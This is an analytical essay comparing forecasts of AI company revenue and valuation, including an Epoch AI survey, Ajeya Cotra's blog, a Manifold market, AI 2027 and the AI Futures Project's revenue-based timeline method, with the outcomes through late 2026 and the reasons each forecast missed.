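Around the beginning of 2025, 421 people forecast the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at the end of that year. Their median forecast was $16 billion and the result was $30.4 billion, according to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*. Half of the forecasters expected machines to be able to do every job better than humans by 2030, so general disbelief in AI doesn't explain why the revenue forecasts were too low.

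An outdated baseline partly explains why the median forecast was too low. The organisers told forecasters that the companies' combined revenue was $4.7 billion, but the OpenAI part dated from August 2024, and the correct total for the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. The median forecast implied growth of 3.4× from the $4.7 billion baseline, compared with actual growth of 4.75×. On a logarithmic scale, the outdated baseline accounts for about half the error and the underestimated growth for the other half. Asking 421 people didn't average out the baseline error, because they all started from the same figure.

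Ajeya Cotra, one of the participants, predicted about $17 billion. On her blog, Planned Obsolescence, she then forecast $110 billion for the same three companies in December 2026, with a 20 percent chance of less than $60 billion and a 20 percent chance of more than $300 billion. By autumn, Anthropic and OpenAI together had reached about $131 billion, not counting xAI. If the total stays there, it will be a little above her median, near the 56th percentile of her range. She describes her forecast as about a fivefold increase, but $110 billion is only 3.6 times the previous December's total, and five times that total would be about $150 billion.

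In February, users of the prediction market Manifold gave a 70 percent chance that "OpenBrain Revenue 45bi 2026 Annual", a prediction from the scenario AI 2027, would be right by late 2026 (*Which "AI 2027" predictions will be right by Late 2026?*). OpenBrain is the scenario's fictional leading AI company, and the rule for deciding which real company counts as OpenBrain is unclear. If Anthropic counts, the answer is almost certainly yes, because at its October rate its revenue for the year would have passed $45 billion in late November. If OpenAI counts, the answer is no. The forecast's Brier score is good (0.09) in the first case and bad (0.49) in the second.

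Predictions of a trillion-dollar listing have often been vaguer still. In June, a source told Reuters that OpenAI could list as early as September at a valuation of up to $1 trillion (Dey (2026), in *OpenAI burned $3.7 billion in first quarter of 2026, The Information reports*). OpenAI has since postponed its listing until 2027, with Altman citing safety concerns. The delay doesn't prove the source wrong, because "could", "as early as" and "up to" allow for almost any outcome.

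Before Anthropic's listing, the research firm New Constructs valued the company at $150 billion, less than a seventh of the value of its outstanding shares at the offer price. Because that estimate was a claim about future profits, the market price can't be used to show that it was wrong.

### AI 2027's economic figures

In April 2025, the forecasting group AI Futures Project published AI 2027, a detailed story about AI progress. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), co-author Eli Lifland says they tried to make the story as plausible as possible at that level of detail, and that its overall timeline was close to Daniel Kokotajlo's median when they began writing. AI 2027 gives no uncertainty intervals for its individual figures, so we can measure their errors but can't tell whether the authors were overconfident.

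AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) compares the pace of real events with the pace in the AI 2027 scenario. OpenAI's valuation grew at one-third of the scenario's pace. It rose from $300 billion when AI 2027 came out to $500 billion six months later, in October 2025, while the scenario's companies reached that level in June, after two months. OpenAI's revenue was slightly ahead of the scenario, at about $20 billion compared with $18 billion.

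The graders estimated that, across all the quantities, progress ran at about 65 percent of the predicted pace. A simple average of all 15 predictions would have given 75 percent, but 7 of them were about computing power, so the graders averaged within categories first, which was a sensible way to handle related predictions. A later grading gave 70 to 90 percent, partly because it left out old predictions, including one about programming tests that had been far too high.

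AI 2027 forecast that the leading AI company would reach $55 billion in annualized revenue and a $2.5 trillion valuation in 2026. Anthropic passed that revenue figure around the middle of the year. At its closing price on 4 December, it was worth $1.66 trillion based on outstanding shares, or about $2.3 trillion fully diluted, both still below the forecast.

The story was therefore too low on revenue and too high on valuation, so it overestimated how much investors would pay for each dollar of revenue. It has them paying 45 times annualized revenue, while Anthropic's fully diluted valuation in December was about 28 times its October run rate. One of the graders, replying to a critic on Second Thoughts, pointed out that the group's 80 percent score for the economic predictions was an average of revenue and valuation. That average hides the fact that the two errors were in opposite directions.

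### Using revenue to date advanced AI

The AI Futures Project also uses revenue to forecast when AI will reach a particular level of ability, which it calls an "Automated Coder". This is AI so good that the leading AI company would rather lose all its human programmers than stop using AI for programming. Christiano's test, by contrast, used revenue only to judge between theories of takeoff.

The method starts from Epoch's capabilities index, which combines AI systems' results on dozens of benchmarks into one number. So far, the leading company's revenue has risen about tenfold for every 15 points on the index:

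R = R₀ × 10^((E − E₀) / 15)

Here E is the index and R is annualized revenue. The forecaster guesses how much revenue the leading company will have when the Automated Coder arrives, converts that to an index value, and estimates when the index will reach it. The index is rising by about 15 points a year, which would mean tenfold revenue growth. The forecast uses 5× to 7× instead, to allow for an expected slowdown.

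The index rose from 154 at the end of 2025 to 161 in the group's summer 2026 update. That seven-point rise should multiply revenue by 2.9.

| Revenue | End of 2025 ($ billion) | Late July to August 2026 ($ billion) | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading company | 20 (OpenAI) | 65 (Anthropic) | 3.3× |
| Both companies together | 30 | 94–105 | 3.1–3.5× |
| Anthropic | 9 | 65 | 7.2× |
| OpenAI | 20 | 29–40 | 1.5–2× |

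The rule fits the leader and the total well, but it fits either company alone badly, because Anthropic was taking market share from OpenAI. In March, Anthropic's share of AI spending by American businesses rose from 24.4 to 30.6 percent in one data set, according to AI Central. The rule still fit the leader because a new leader took over with a similar share of the total. The fit is also less impressive than it looks, since the rule was probably chosen when most of these figures were already known.

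The next quarter was a better test. Anthropic grew 25 percent from the end of July to the end of October, equivalent to 2.4× a year. Growth of 5× to 7× a year would have meant 50 to 63 percent over the quarter. A single quarter is weak evidence, but the forecast may have allowed for too little slowdown.

Revenue can also change for reasons unrelated to ability. If it changes by a factor of f for such a reason, the formula produces an error of 15 × log₁₀ f points on the index.

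- If a developer halves its prices and usage stays the same, revenue falls as if its AI had become 4.5 points worse, or nearly four months of progress.
- If a developer short of chips raises the share it uses to serve customers from 40 to 60 percent, revenue could rise by half. That looks like 2.6 points, or two months of progress.
- Anthropic's gain in market share in March would look like 1.5 points even if total spending had stayed the same.

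The paper acknowledges that its method leaves out how developers divide their computing power and how much profit they make on it. If a developer keeps its best systems for its own research, as Kokotajlo suggested it might, this omission could matter most when the forecast is most important.

Slow adoption also means that some of the revenue growth the method attributes to better AI is a delayed effect of earlier improvements. You and Bye expect that revenue would keep growing for a while even if AI models stopped improving, because many customers are still learning to use the existing ones.

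The largest uncertainty is how much revenue would correspond to an Automated Coder. A comment on *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) suggests watching for when AI for coding is about to earn more than all software engineers combined. If 30 million engineers earn an average of $50,000 a year, both rough guesses, that threshold is $1.5 trillion a year. But competition could push the price of AI programming down to a tenth of a human wage, in which case AI could do all the work for $150 billion a year.

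The table shows how long it would take to reach each figure from Anthropic's $81 billion at the end of October 2026:

| Annualized revenue when coding is automated | Growth of 10× a year | 5× a year | 2.4× a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| $150 billion | 3 months | 5 months | 8 months |
| $1,500 billion | 15 months | 22 months | 40 months |

The AI Futures Project gives revenue less weight than its preferred measure, how much AI speeds up programmers. It is somewhat encouraged that these two measures, and a third based on the length of tasks AI can complete, lead to similar dates. This agreement is weaker support than it seems, because all three measures rise when programming agents improve. The group also chose the uncertain inputs for all three and admits that it may have leaned towards its existing views.

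### Forecasts and results

| Forecast | Outcome | Main source of error |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, early 2026: Anthropic passes OpenAI in August, at $43 billion | About 20 March, at $24 billion | Anthropic's surge in early 2026 |
| Epoch AI, slower version: December 2026 | The same | A temporary slowdown treated as lasting |
| Anthropic, late 2025: run rate of $20–26 billion in 2026 | $81 billion by the end of October | Demand for programming agents |
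| Anthropic, May 2026: $10.9 billion in the second quarter | $11.6 billion | Small, as the quarter was half over |
| Investors, October 2026: $74 billion for Anthropic at the end of the year | $81 billion by the end of October | Two weak months treated as a trend |
| OpenAI, October 2026: $70 billion by the end of the year | $50 billion at the end of November | A target set just after a successful launch |
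| Survey of 421 people: $16 billion for three developers at the end of 2025 | $30.4 billion | An old baseline and faster growth than expected |
| Cotra: $110 billion for three developers in December 2026 | About $131 billion for two of them by autumn | Faster growth than expected; not yet final |
| Manifold, February 2026: 70 percent for $45 billion of revenue in 2026 | Yes for Anthropic, no for OpenAI | An unclear rule |
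| AI 2027: $55 billion of revenue and a $2.5 trillion valuation in 2026 | $81 billion; $1.66 trillion, or $2.3 trillion fully diluted | Investors paid less per dollar of revenue |
| AI Futures Project, 2026: growth of 5–7× a year | 2.4× a year from August to October | Possibly too little slowdown; only one quarter |
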